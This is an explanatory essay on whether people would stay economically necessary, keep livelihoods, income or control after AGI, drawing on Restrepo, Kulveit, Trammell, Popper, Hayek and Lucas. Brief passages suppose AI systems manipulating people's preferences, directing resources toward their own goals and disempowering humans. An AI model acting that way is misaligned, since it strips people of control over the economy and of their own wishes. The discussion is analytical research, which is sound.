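# Can we predict whether people will remain part of the economy after advanced AI?

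## What does it mean for people to remain economically necessary?

Most households today live on wages, and almost everything they buy takes human work to make. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether either would still be true once AI systems could do nearly all work. Some think machines would undercut people at every job, wages would fall below the cost of living, and most people would depend on whoever owned the machines. Others think people would keep working, because even a vast number of machines would have better uses than replacing everyone, or because customers would still want a person to serve them. A third group thinks jobs matter less, because people could live on income from property or public payments, as retired people already do, provided the law continued to protect that income.

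People who hold these views often talk past one another, because "remaining in the economy" can mean several things. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), argues both that much of today's work may never go to machines and that the economy would get along without the people doing it. Whether that counts as people keeping their place depends on which of four claims one has in mind:

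1. **Necessity.** Output needs human work.
2. **Livelihood.** People can earn a living by working.
3. **Income.** People hold enough income or wealth to live on, from any source.
4. **Control.** Production follows what people want, and people can keep it so.

A human-retaining outcome is a lasting economy in which people keep a place in at least one of these senses. Anyone who predicts such an outcome has to say which sense they mean, because people can keep a place in one sense but not in another.

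### How the four claims come apart

We can judge how necessary people are to the economy by what would happen if many of them stopped working. Restrepo observes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the world of his model it would hardly be affected. But being necessary does not guarantee a living. Slave plantations depended on the work of people who were paid no wages. Even free workers can earn little when their work is needed. In an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett recounts that scarce farmland kept wages near the minimum for survival for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, although no machine could replace farm laborers.

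People can also earn a living without being economically necessary. Suppose an economy has an output of 100, of which 60 goes to workers. Machines then raise output to 1,000, while labor income rises only to 70. If the number of workers stays the same, the average wage rises by about 17%, while labor's share of total income falls from 60% to 7%. Both measures are accurate, but the share suggests that workers are on their way out, while the wage shows that they are earning more. Restrepo's model is an extreme version of this, in which wages stay positive while labor's share of income goes to zero.

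Average pay can rise while most workers earn less. Suppose the economy has 100 workers, who at first earn 0.6 each. If total pay later rises to 70 but ten workers take 40 of it, the other ninety get 0.33 each, 44% less than before. The 17% average raise also measures purchasing power over output in general. A family that spends most of its money on food and rent could end up poorer if land and energy became expensive while everything else became cheap. A forecast about livelihoods therefore has to specify which workers it covers and compare their pay with the price of necessities.

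The income claim is true of a pensioner, but the livelihood claim is not. Barnett likewise separates wages from welfare, because dividends, government support or charity could keep people comfortable after their wages had collapsed. The difficulty is supporting most people this way. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that wages have given most households their claim on what the economy produces. Today's pensioners draw on the taxes and profits of an economy full of workers. In the example above, 930 of the 1,000 is not paid as wages. Whether people in general are rich or destitute depends on who has a claim to that 930, which can't be determined from what machines can do.

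The control claim is the most demanding. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base their case on the size of US consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for work, which makes up about 60%. Farmers, shippers and baristas get coffee to consumers because consumers have money to spend, and they have it mainly because they work. People also steer production deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues argue that both kinds of influence depend on the economy needing people, so both would weaken if it could run without them. They distinguish two bad outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy's resources. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich by standard measures, for instance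 because machines outbid them for land and energy.

The earlier numbers can illustrate the relative kind. Suppose that at the start people receive all output, 60 in wages and 40 from property. After the boom they get 70 in wages and still 40 from property, while the remaining 890 stays inside firms that AI systems run and that spend it on more computing. People's income rises by 10%, but the share of output they command falls from 100% to 11%. The arithmetic doesn't require this split. If people still owned the machines and could enforce their ownership, they could direct the whole 1,000 without working, and would have income and control without necessity or livelihood. The figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite come from a period when people did the work, the spending and the voting, so we can't tell from them how well ownership and votes would hold up on their own.

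None of the four is a claim about what people are worth, and a person can be economically superfluous without being worth any less. As *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* argues at length, care, friendship and parenting can matter deeply even when nobody pays for them, and even when machines can imitate some of their results.

### The economic terms

Economists usually state these claims with a production function, a formula that gives total output for any combination of inputs. A common textbook version, the Cobb-Douglas function, is

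Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ

where Y is output, L is labor, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b set how strongly output responds to each input.

The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more unit of labor, with the other inputs unchanged. In a competitive market it sets the wage, because an employer who paid more would lose money on the last worker hired, and one who paid less would lose workers to a rival. For the Cobb-Douglas function, the marginal product is a · Y / L. Multiplying this wage by the number of workers, L, gives total pay of a · Y, so the labor share, the fraction of total income that goes to people for their work, is a.

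Statisticians estimate the labor share from pay and output data. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), put it at 52.8% for nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use is for GDP as a whole.) The share hit this low even though hours worked in those businesses rose by 0.2% over the year.

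How badly an economy needs its workers depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of zero, inputs work only in fixed proportions, like one driver per truck. At an elasticity of one, as in the Cobb-Douglas function, machines can replace some workers, but each further replacement takes more machines, and they can never replace all the workers. At an infinite elasticity, machines can fully replace workers.

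In the earlier example, the economy has an output of 1,000 and labor income of 70. If its production function is Cobb-Douglas, with a equal to 0.07, output without any workers would be zero. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, it would be 930. The accounts are identical in both cases. A small experiment would hardly help either, because removing one worker in a hundred lowers output by about 0.7 under either function. Both functions can therefore fit data from an economy in which nearly everyone works, even though workers are necessary only under Cobb-Douglas.

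A fixed factor is an input that investment cannot expand much. Land is the standard example. Suppose the exponents on labor and capital add up to 0.9 and land accounts for the remaining 0.1. Doubling the workers and machines then raises output by only 87%, so output per worker and the wage both fall by about 7%. Better technology (a higher A) raises both. Fixed factors matter here because AI systems that can replace workers add to the effective labor supply, which could grow as fast as factories can produce chips and robots, while the amount of land stays the same.

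The subsistence wage is the lowest wage on which a person can live. The livelihood claim fails when pay drops below it, even if everyone who wants a job can find one. Compute is computing capacity, treated as an input to production alongside labor and capital. Restrepo measures it as the number of computations that the economy's chips and data centers can perform per unit of time, and for physical jobs he broadens it to include energy.

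### What counts as AGI

AI able to replace people across the board is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but its definition is unsettled enough to affect whether people would remain economically necessary after it arrives. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to judge for themselves, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Australian specialists disputed the announcement in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). If Brockman is right by some definition, that kind of AGI has arrived while most adults still have jobs, so we can infer little about the future of work from its arrival alone.

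The AI evaluation group METR quotes an early definition of AGI from 1997, which came out of debates on international security. It described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels of AGI based on non-physical tasks. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly added a condition that the systems generate around $100 billion in returns for early investors, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. In April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted that this clause was no longer in the contract.

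These definitions leave large gaps for questions about human work. If AGI only has to do "most" valuable work, the rest might still be enough to employ everybody. A definition that covers only cognitive tasks leaves out nursing, plumbing and construction. Barnett closes both gaps by requiring a functional substitute for human workers in all labor tasks, including physical and newly invented ones. Restrepo requires that a finite amount of compute be enough to do any kind of valuable work, and stresses that a job that can be automated may not be worth automating. From here on, AGI means AI that can do all economically useful work, including physical work, given enough computing power and machines. Nobody has built AI that meets this definition.

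### How strong is the claim, and about when?

Two people can agree on the sense and the definition but still make different claims, because claims about the future economy vary in strength.

| Strength | What the speaker asserts | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | An economy with this outcome could exist | One consistent model or real case | A demonstration that no such economy can exist |
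| Conditional | The outcome follows if stated conditions hold | A valid derivation from those conditions | A case where the conditions hold and the outcome fails |
| Likely default | The outcome will probably come about unless people act to change course | Evidence that the conditions will probably hold and that nothing will override them | Evidence that they probably will not hold, or of a stronger opposing force |
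| Guaranteed | The outcome will come about in any case | An argument that covers every realistic case | One realistic counterexample |

Restrepo's main results describe what happens to wages if AI becomes able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, compute grows without limit, and markets are competitive. He does not say how probable these assumptions are. People tend to overstate claims like this when they repeat them. Restrepo wrote of an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work "may never be automated," but Fortune (2026) reported his argument as a forecast that most human work won't be.

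The claim that AI will exclude people can be made at the same four strengths, and mixing them up makes compatible claims look contradictory. For example, "people could keep their livelihoods" and "people could lose their livelihoods" can both be true, because each claims only that something is possible. One realistic counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee of future jobs, but it is not evidence that jobs will probably disappear.

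A prediction's time horizon matters as much as its strength. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of human wages crashing below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are his own judgments, based on economic reasoning and not calculated from data, but they show how much the horizon can change the answer. He also thinks it plausible that wages will hold up or rise for many years after AGI arrives, so he could be quoted on either side if the dates were left out. Restrepo's results describe where an economy ends up as time goes to infinity, and give no dates.

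A claim about 2035 can rest largely on things that people can already partly observe, such as what AI systems cost to run, how quickly firms adopt them, how many robots factories can build, and which laws are in force. A claim about the far future cannot rest on these, since every present firm, technology and constitution may be gone by then. It needs something that would outlast them. One candidate is the finite supply of land and energy. Another is a way of keeping ownership in human hands through unprecedented upheavals, which is much harder to establish. A 17% rise in wages by 2035 would be compatible with almost any wage in 2135.

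## Can the structure of a future economy be predicted at all?

In July 2026 a group of economists warned that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in much less time. Fortune (2026) reported that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence called for an "all hands on deck" effort to steer the technology because the size and timing of its effects are so uncertain. Describing the economy after such a change is even harder. Three arguments from twentieth-century philosophy and economics, none of them about AI, suggest that some forecasts of this kind are impossible however much data economists collect.

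### Nobody can know future discoveries in advance

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his argument from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will know later, because anyone who could properly describe a future discovery would already have made it. He supported the claim about future knowledge with a separate proof, published only in 1982, that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results. He meant the proof to cover calculating machines as well as people, so a society could not avoid the limit by using its own computer.

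Anyone who asks about the economy after AGI has already assumed one big discovery, so Popper's argument doesn't apply to that one. People can also know what an invention will do without knowing how to build it. AGI, for example, is defined by what it can do. But the argument still applies to whatever people and machines discover afterwards. AGI could do research, so discoveries would probably come faster than they do now, and a new source of energy or a new weapon could change who holds wealth and power. A forecast for twenty years after AGI has to hold true whatever those discoveries turn out to be.

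According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from prophecies ("Y will happen"). He considered conditional predictions a normal way of testing economic theories, but thought long-term prophecies about human society were impossible. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated, changes little and repeats itself, but human society has none of these properties.

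Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, because a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. People on both sides of the debate about work make this mistake. Some infer from the new jobs of the past two centuries that there will always be new jobs, and others infer from labor's falling share of US income that it will keep falling to zero. Either trend might continue, but to predict that it will, someone would have to identify the conditions that sustain it and show that they would persist after AGI. The philosopher Hudelson, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that Popper never showed that there can be no laws of social development, but even if he is right, forecasters would have to find such a law before they could use it.

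### Patterns are easier to predict than particulars

Popper's obstacle is knowledge that does not exist yet. The economist Friedrich Hayek described a different one in his Nobel Prize lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). Prices and wages depend on what every buyer, seller and worker knows, and no observer can gather all of these facts, even though they already exist. Averages are enough to predict the pressure of a gas, but not the prices and wages in a market, which also depend on how the market's parts are connected.

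Economists can still make what Hayek called pattern predictions, which describe the general character of an outcome without the details. His own example was his theory that unemployment arises when workers are in the wrong industries for what people want to buy, and that it will not go away until relative wages change. He could not say what any particular wage would have to be, but he said the theory would be false if, for instance, wages rose across the board, the money supply stayed constant and unemployment did not follow. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method, adds that a model of a complex system may leave out so much that even complete data would not yield a full explanation.

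Hayek compared predicting an economy to predicting a ball game between evenly matched players. To predict the result, you would need to know the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one is being played and what sorts of moves to expect.

Hayek's spectator doesn't know the score in advance but does know the rules. Economists who describe a market today likewise know that workers own their labor, that firms compete and that buyers keep what they pay for. AGI is unusual because it might change these rules. If the rules stayed the same, economists could work out patterns for the new economy much as they do for this one, but not if AGI replaced them with rules economists didn't know.

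### Old relationships can break under new conditions

In the 1960s and 1970s, forecasting models implied that a government could buy lasting gains in output and employment by accepting more inflation. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), showed how past data could display that trade-off even though the policy would fail. In his example, a business sees the price of its own product rise but can't tell at once whether customers want more of it or whether all prices are rising. So businesses produce more than usual when inflation is higher than they expected:

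output above normal = c × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose c is 0.5 and everyone expects 2% inflation because it has averaged that for years. A line fitted to past data will then show that the percentage by which output exceeds normal equals 0.5 × inflation − 1. The line predicts that permanent inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above normal. But once businesses expect 6%, they stop mistaking inflation for higher demand, and output returns to normal. The prediction fails because the −1 came from people's expectation of 2% inflation, which the new policy changed.

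Short-run forecasts can be accurate despite this problem. Lucas noted that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and seldom used data from before 1947, which helped them stay accurate over a few quarters. He argued that this accuracy was compatible with unlimited uncertainty about the long run. By the same reasoning, someone who correctly predicts AI's effect on employment every year until 2031 will not have shown that they can predict its effect in 2060.

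*All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) summarizes Lucas's remedy, which was to build models on people's tastes, technology and the available resources, because these don't change when policy does. AGI would change technology by definition, and may change tastes too. Lucas was mainly concerned with how people adjust to new policies, and mentioned technological change as a separate reason why equations change over time, so his argument extends to AGI only by analogy. Still, an elasticity of substitution estimated today measures how well existing machines replace workers, so it is of little use for predicting the effects of machines that can do everything.

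Lucas thought economists could forecast how people would respond to stable rules that they understood well. He was much less hopeful about novel policies. He wrote that working out the exact effect of a 1962 US tax credit for investment would be difficult, "or perhaps impossible", because the policy had been so new. AGI would be much less familiar to people than a tax credit, so by the same reasoning their response to it would be even harder to forecast.

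### Assumptions hidden in the choice of variables

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Jan Kulveit, who was also lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, applies this kind of doubt directly to AGI. He describes an economic model as a projection, in which the economist reduces a world with an enormous number of features to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics after that is usually right. The hard part is choosing what to keep, and an economist with different intuitions could usually have found different mathematics that led to a different conclusion.

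He grants that economists were mostly right to assume that earlier technologies would not change the economy's basic structure. Technologists expected instant communication and free access to knowledge to transform society, and they were mostly wrong. He thinks AGI is different because it could break assumptions so basic that economists rarely write them down. One is that only humans consume, which would be false if AI systems owned wealth and spent it on their own goals. Another is that property is secure, though a property right is often a database entry that a state chooses to enforce.

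Models also usually take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares adults living alongside AGI to a five-year-old with her parents. The parents can usually change what the child wants, often just by explaining consequences or showing her something new. If AI systems could do the same to adults, economists could not treat what people want as fixed and then ask how well the economy provides it.

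Economists who model competition assume that they can count the competitors. This is easy when the competitors are people, but AI systems can be copied, split and merged. If a thousand firms all run copies of one system, it is unclear whether they would behave like a thousand rivals or like a single firm. Firms exist partly because organizing work internally is sometimes cheaper than buying it on the market. AI may lower both costs, so the size of future firms is just as uncertain.

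The distinction between capital and labor may matter most for wages. A tractor is capital. People can own it and build more of it, but it makes few decisions and learns nothing. A farmer provides labor, which involves both learning and making decisions. AGI would combine capital and labor, because people could manufacture it like a tractor and it would learn and make decisions like a farmer.

In the Cobb-Douglas function from the previous section, an economist's choice to count AI as capital or as labor determines whether the wage rises or falls. Suppose the exponent is 0.6 on labor and 0.4 on capital. If AI counts as capital and doubles the amount of capital, output and the wage both rise by 32%. If AI counts as labor and doubles the number of effective workers, output rises by 52%, but the wage falls by 24% because output grows less than the number of workers.

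Kulveit does not claim that economists have never considered such things. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh discussed eight standard economic assumptions that AI might unsettle. But an economist who works on advanced AI replied to Kulveit's essay that reviewers dislike unfamiliar setups, and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish. If that is typical, agreement among published models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models may share assumptions that reviewers expect.

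Kulveit sees two sound ways to respond. An economist can do a broader analysis that examines what each doubtful assumption depends on. A question about property then becomes one about government, and perhaps about military technology, and the answer has to be a probability distribution. Forecasts and policy recommendations require this broader analysis. Or the economist can do a narrower one that models a single mechanism, lists the assumptions and states where the model stops applying. Kulveit objects to presenting the narrower kind of work as the broader kind. Often the paper itself is careful, but the summaries and posts that most people read leave out the caveats, as happened when the press reported Restrepo's conditional results as a forecast.

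### Ten assumptions at 60% each

To show how quickly doubts add up, Kulveit uses the idea of a crucial consideration, one that would reverse a conclusion if it turned out otherwise. Imagine that an analysis depends on ten of them, and that the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right. An analysis that takes the usual view every time then holds with probability

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. He concludes that it would have basically no practical relevance.

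The 60% is only an illustration, and multiplying is correct only if the ten assumptions are independent, which they probably aren't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments keep control of advanced AI. If they do, each assumption has a 90% chance of holding, because the same governments protect property, limit manipulation and keep markets open. If they don't, each has a 30% chance. The average is still 60%, but the chance that all ten hold is now about 17%, almost thirty times the 0.6% from simple multiplication. Correlation can also lower the chance. Kulveit points out that some economists combine assumptions that make each other less likely, for instance that people can copy AI freely and that AI's time is scarce enough to leave work for humans. In that case the true figure is below 0.6%.

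Not all ten affect every conclusion, either. Secure property matters a lot to the claim that people could live on dividends, and much less to the claim that wages would fall. If only three of the ten affect a particular result, the chance that all three go the usual way is 22%. And if each surprise did reverse a yes-or-no answer, two surprises would cancel out. The answer would then be right whenever an even number of the ten went the unusual way, which happens almost exactly half the time, even though the reasoning behind it would nearly always be wrong.

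This uncertainty doesn't support the opposite conclusion either. Ten yes-or-no considerations can turn out in 1,024 ways. On Kulveit's numbers, all ten are unlikely to go the usual way, but each of the other 1,023 combinations is even less likely, and the chance that all ten go the unusual way is 0.01%. An account of human exclusion that needs every standard assumption to fail is therefore less likely to be right than an account of continued employment that needs them all to hold. Anyone who is confident in either direction has to show that their conclusion holds across many of these combinations.

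In the comments on the essay, one reader asked for an actual model whose conclusion fails because of an assumption like these. The reader thought forecasts of explosive growth, or of a shrinking labor share, would hold even if AIs were consumers and preferences changed. Kulveit named two works: *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, and *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the Stanford economist Philip Trammell. He said their central assumptions were implicit and unlikely, with a probability of roughly one in a thousand for Acemoglu's and one in a hundred for Trammell's. This does not quite answer the request, since a conclusion can be true even if its assumptions are false. A commenter then suggested that most of the objections to Trammell's work were that AI might turn against people or that law and markets might break down, and that a short disclaimer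 would cover both.

In a better reply, Kulveit imagined a rich philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge because they are more reliable than human trustees. The foundation keeps its inventions and reinvests everything it earns. The AI systems do what the founder asked and the law works as it should, yet no person receives any of the income. So obedient AI and secure property don't guarantee that people receive the income from capital. The example shows only that this could happen, not how much wealth would end up in such foundations.

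In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell gave a more relevant example of how a model can fail. Many models divide a job into tasks and classify each by whether AI can do it. Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI, told him why this can mislead. Suppose she has to email him about a subject and then discuss it with him on a call, and AI can write the email but can't take the call. A task model implies that handing over the email would roughly double her productivity. In fact she would save no time, because writing the email is how she prepares for the call, and reading and remembering the AI's wording would take her longer. The model wrongly assumes that the two tasks are separable.

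Trammell also suspects that economists divide work into tasks partly because a US government database happened to list them. This is an example of Hayek's 1974 complaint that economists treat things as important because they can measure them. Trammell now considers economic theory "primarily a destructive project," most useful for showing that a seemingly inevitable outcome need not happen.

### Predictions that remain possible

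Conditional forecasts hold up against all of these objections if forecasters state their conditions. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a model that projects output, wages and unemployment from an assumed path for AI's abilities between 2026 and 2030. They ran it for modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a point. Anyone can compare these figures with what happens. If AI's abilities follow the modest path but unemployment rises by five points, and nothing else explains the rise, the model was wrong about how the economy responds.

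A conditional forecast can't show whether its condition will come true, and people who agree on the condition may still disagree about the outcome. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. Published estimates vary widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years with scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek in which output grows by up to 18% a year, a rate that would make the economy more than five times as large in ten years. We can check forecasts for this decade against what happens, but we can't test forecasts about AGI until someone builds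 it.

Accounting identities are safer, because they are true by definition. For example, the average wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per worker. An optimist who expects the share to fall from 60% to 6% without wages falling must therefore also expect output per worker to rise at least tenfold, and a pessimist who expects wages to fall despite a tenfold rise must expect a share below 6%. We can use the identity to check whether a forecast is consistent, but not to predict how far the share will fall.

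Identities also depend on how statisticians define what they measure. In the same Epoch AI interview, Trammell explains that real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by their share of spending. Output of a good that makes up 0.1% of spending can grow tenfold in a year and add less than one percentage point to GDP growth. Goods also tend to lose their share of spending once they become very cheap, as food has. Trammell therefore thinks measured growth in a fully automated economy could be unremarkable for a while, even as the world came to look very different. If so, people who rely on GDP to judge whether AGI has changed the economy could miss the change.

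Physical limits don't depend on today's institutions, which makes them useful for predicting the far future. Trammell thinks it more likely than not that growth will reach about 30% a year within five decades, and calculates that 25 years at that rate would make the economy about 700 times larger. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of energy. If energy use grew in proportion, it would reach 14,000 terawatts, or 8% of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Ten more years would take it past 100%. So whatever new technology is invented, the economy would have to grow more slowly, use far less energy per unit of output or expand beyond the Earth.

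We can't tell from that who would get the energy. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, so food for eight billion people contains less than a twentieth of the energy the world uses today, though growing it takes more. An economy 700 times larger could feed everyone with a tiny fraction of its resources, or it could use the farmland for solar panels instead.

According to selection arguments, whatever grows faster or competes better will eventually dominate, whether or not anyone wants it to. Hayek made one himself when he said that markets regularly displace other ways of organizing an economy because they use knowledge scattered among many people. These arguments don't depend on forecasting particular inventions, so they avoid much of Popper's objection. Trammell applies this reasoning to countries, which may keep racing to grow for military reasons even if each would prefer to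 be safer. Pessimists about human work similarly argue that firms that run without people will take over if they grow faster.

Selection makes the direction of change easier to predict than its timing. Suppose firms without human workers start with 1% of the economy and grow by 10% a year, while the rest grow by 5%. They would need about 99 years to reach half of the economy. If the firms without workers grew by 30% a year, they would need about 22. The direction also depends on the conditions of competition. Firms without people won't grow faster if customers avoid them or the law taxes them heavily, and Hayek said that markets displace other systems only where governments do not suppress them. Nobody can be sure that competition will push people out without knowing that no government will stop it for as long as the process takes, or be sure that people will keep their place without knowing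 that governments will stop it or that there will be nothing to stop. Both predictions rest on a prophecy about politics, which Popper's argument gives us no reason to trust.

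## How well have experts predicted the effects of machines on work?

For at least two hundred years, people have forecast how machines would affect workers, so we can check how often they were right. Four of these forecasts often come up in arguments about AI. Not all of them failed, and those that did failed for different reasons.

### Four famous forecasts

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of his day, had long believed that machinery benefited everybody. In 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to explain why he had changed his mind. He imagined an employer who pays £13,000 a year in wages for goods worth £15,000, making a £2,000 profit. One year the employer has half the workers build a machine, while the others produce £7,500 of goods. After taking the usual £2,000, the employer has £5,500 left for the next year's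 wages. The employer is no poorer, because he now owns the machine, but he can pay fewer than half the workers.

Ricardo concluded that machines could hurt workers as a class and often did. He gave no dates, and he thought the harm would usually be milder than in his example, because inventions arrive gradually and employers can pay for machines out of new savings. The economic historian Robert Allen later estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, wages rose by 123%, faster than output per worker. Most workers therefore waited decades for their share, and some, such as handloom weavers, lost their trade. This record fits what Ricardo wrote. The wage growth after 1840 refutes the stronger claim that machines keep workers poor for good, but he did not make that claim.

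In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren," John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years, barring major wars and large population growth, and that people might share the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week. He expected "technological unemployment" to be only a temporary phase. Output per person in Britain and the United States is already more than four times its 1930 level, in line with his prediction, despite a world war and a lot of population growth. But employees of private US firms still work about 34 hours a week, so a fifteen-hour week by 2030 is very unlikely.

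*You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's point that people could work less through longer childhoods, longer retirements and more holidays, as well as shorter weeks. Keynes's forecast is a little more accurate when these are counted, though still not very accurate. Tabarrok also compares a 40% unemployment rate with a move from a five-day week to a three-day week. Both cut work by 40%, but with unemployment two-fifths of workers lose their wages, while with the shorter week everyone gets two more days off. Knowing how much work will be left is therefore not enough to predict whether people can live on it.

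In March 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum titled "The Triple Revolution." The committee argued that computers combined with automatic machinery would produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labor, so most people could no longer rely on jobs for income. It wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. It gave no dates, but wrote that the new era had already begun. The forecast was wrong for the decades that followed. US unemployment fell from about 5% to 3.5% by 1969, and the number of Americans with jobs has since grown from about 70 million to more than 160 million. A commission that Johnson appointed was more accurate when it reported in 1966 that technology eliminates particular jobs but not the need for human work.

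The most quoted recent figure comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of AI researchers judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill it needs. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%. Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs could be automated in "perhaps a decade or two," but said they were not estimating how many would be.

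"The Future of Employment" estimated in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, based on what machines could do. US employment has grown since then, which refutes the popular reading that those jobs were about to disappear, but not the paper's estimate of what machines could do. That estimate depended heavily on the method, however. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn scored the tasks within each job instead of whole occupations, and got 9%.

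The ranking of occupations is easier to test than the total, and it looks inaccurate. Frey and Osborne's model gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance of being automatable and application software developers a 4% chance. In Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), the host, Spencer Greenberg, describes using an AI coding tool to finish software projects in a few days that would have taken him a month. Restaurants still employ cooks, and developers haven't disappeared either, but Frey and Osborne misjudged which skills would be hard to automate.

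### What a record of failed alarms proves

Many people find this history reassuring. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in *Should We Fear an AI-Induced Jobs Apocalypse*, writes that technology has repeatedly disrupted labor markets without causing permanent mass unemployment. One reason is that people keep inventing occupations. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil notes that about 60% of Americans in 2018 worked in occupations that had not existed in 1940. Still, in a survey that Wladawsky-Berger cites, the average American put the chance of losing their job within five years at 22%, higher than during the financial crisis of 2007–09.

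The past two centuries of high employment don't help us choose between two views about the future of work. One is that people will always find new work, however capable machines become. The other is that they will find it only as long as there is useful work machines can't do. Both views predict high employment over that period, because no machine could do everything. The history is strong evidence against a third view, that every big labor-saving technology soon causes mass unemployment, but few people who worry about AGI hold it.

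A forecast about work can also fail because the machines it expects aren't built in time. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. They were nowhere near that by 1985, so nobody found out how such machines would affect employment. The Triple Revolution made much the same mistake. These failures are a good reason to distrust forecasts of when machines will be able to do something, but they are weak evidence about what would happen to jobs if machines could do it. Horses, for comparison, kept working through a century of steam engines and were replaced only when motors could do nearly everything they did.

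The list of failed alarms is also selective. Handloom weavers and telephone operators who expected machines to take their jobs were right, but people rarely remember their predictions as forecasts about the economy.

Enthusiasts who predict imminent upheaval have mostly been wrong about the timing, as have pessimists. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected accelerating technology to push the economy into a new era of growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* found that US growth had instead stayed on trend. It exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from COVID-19. Kurzweil himself called the missing productivity boom a puzzle in his 2024 book. If machines were already replacing workers on balance, output per hour should have been rising much faster.

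### What today's experts expect

Karger and colleagues made the most thorough attempt so far to find out what experts now believe. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took about eight hours. Respondents first gave the probability of three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as a professional:

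- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews like a good PhD student and handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. Robots can load the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days, and could replace nearly all of a company's customer service staff. Robotic taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
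- **Rapid progress.** AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, manages companies like a highly competent chief executive and compresses years of research into months or days. Robots do housework and plumbing faster and more reliably than most people.

Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Even the rapid scenario falls short of AGI, because AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all. It also describes only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge for themselves how far regulation, habit or cost would delay its use.

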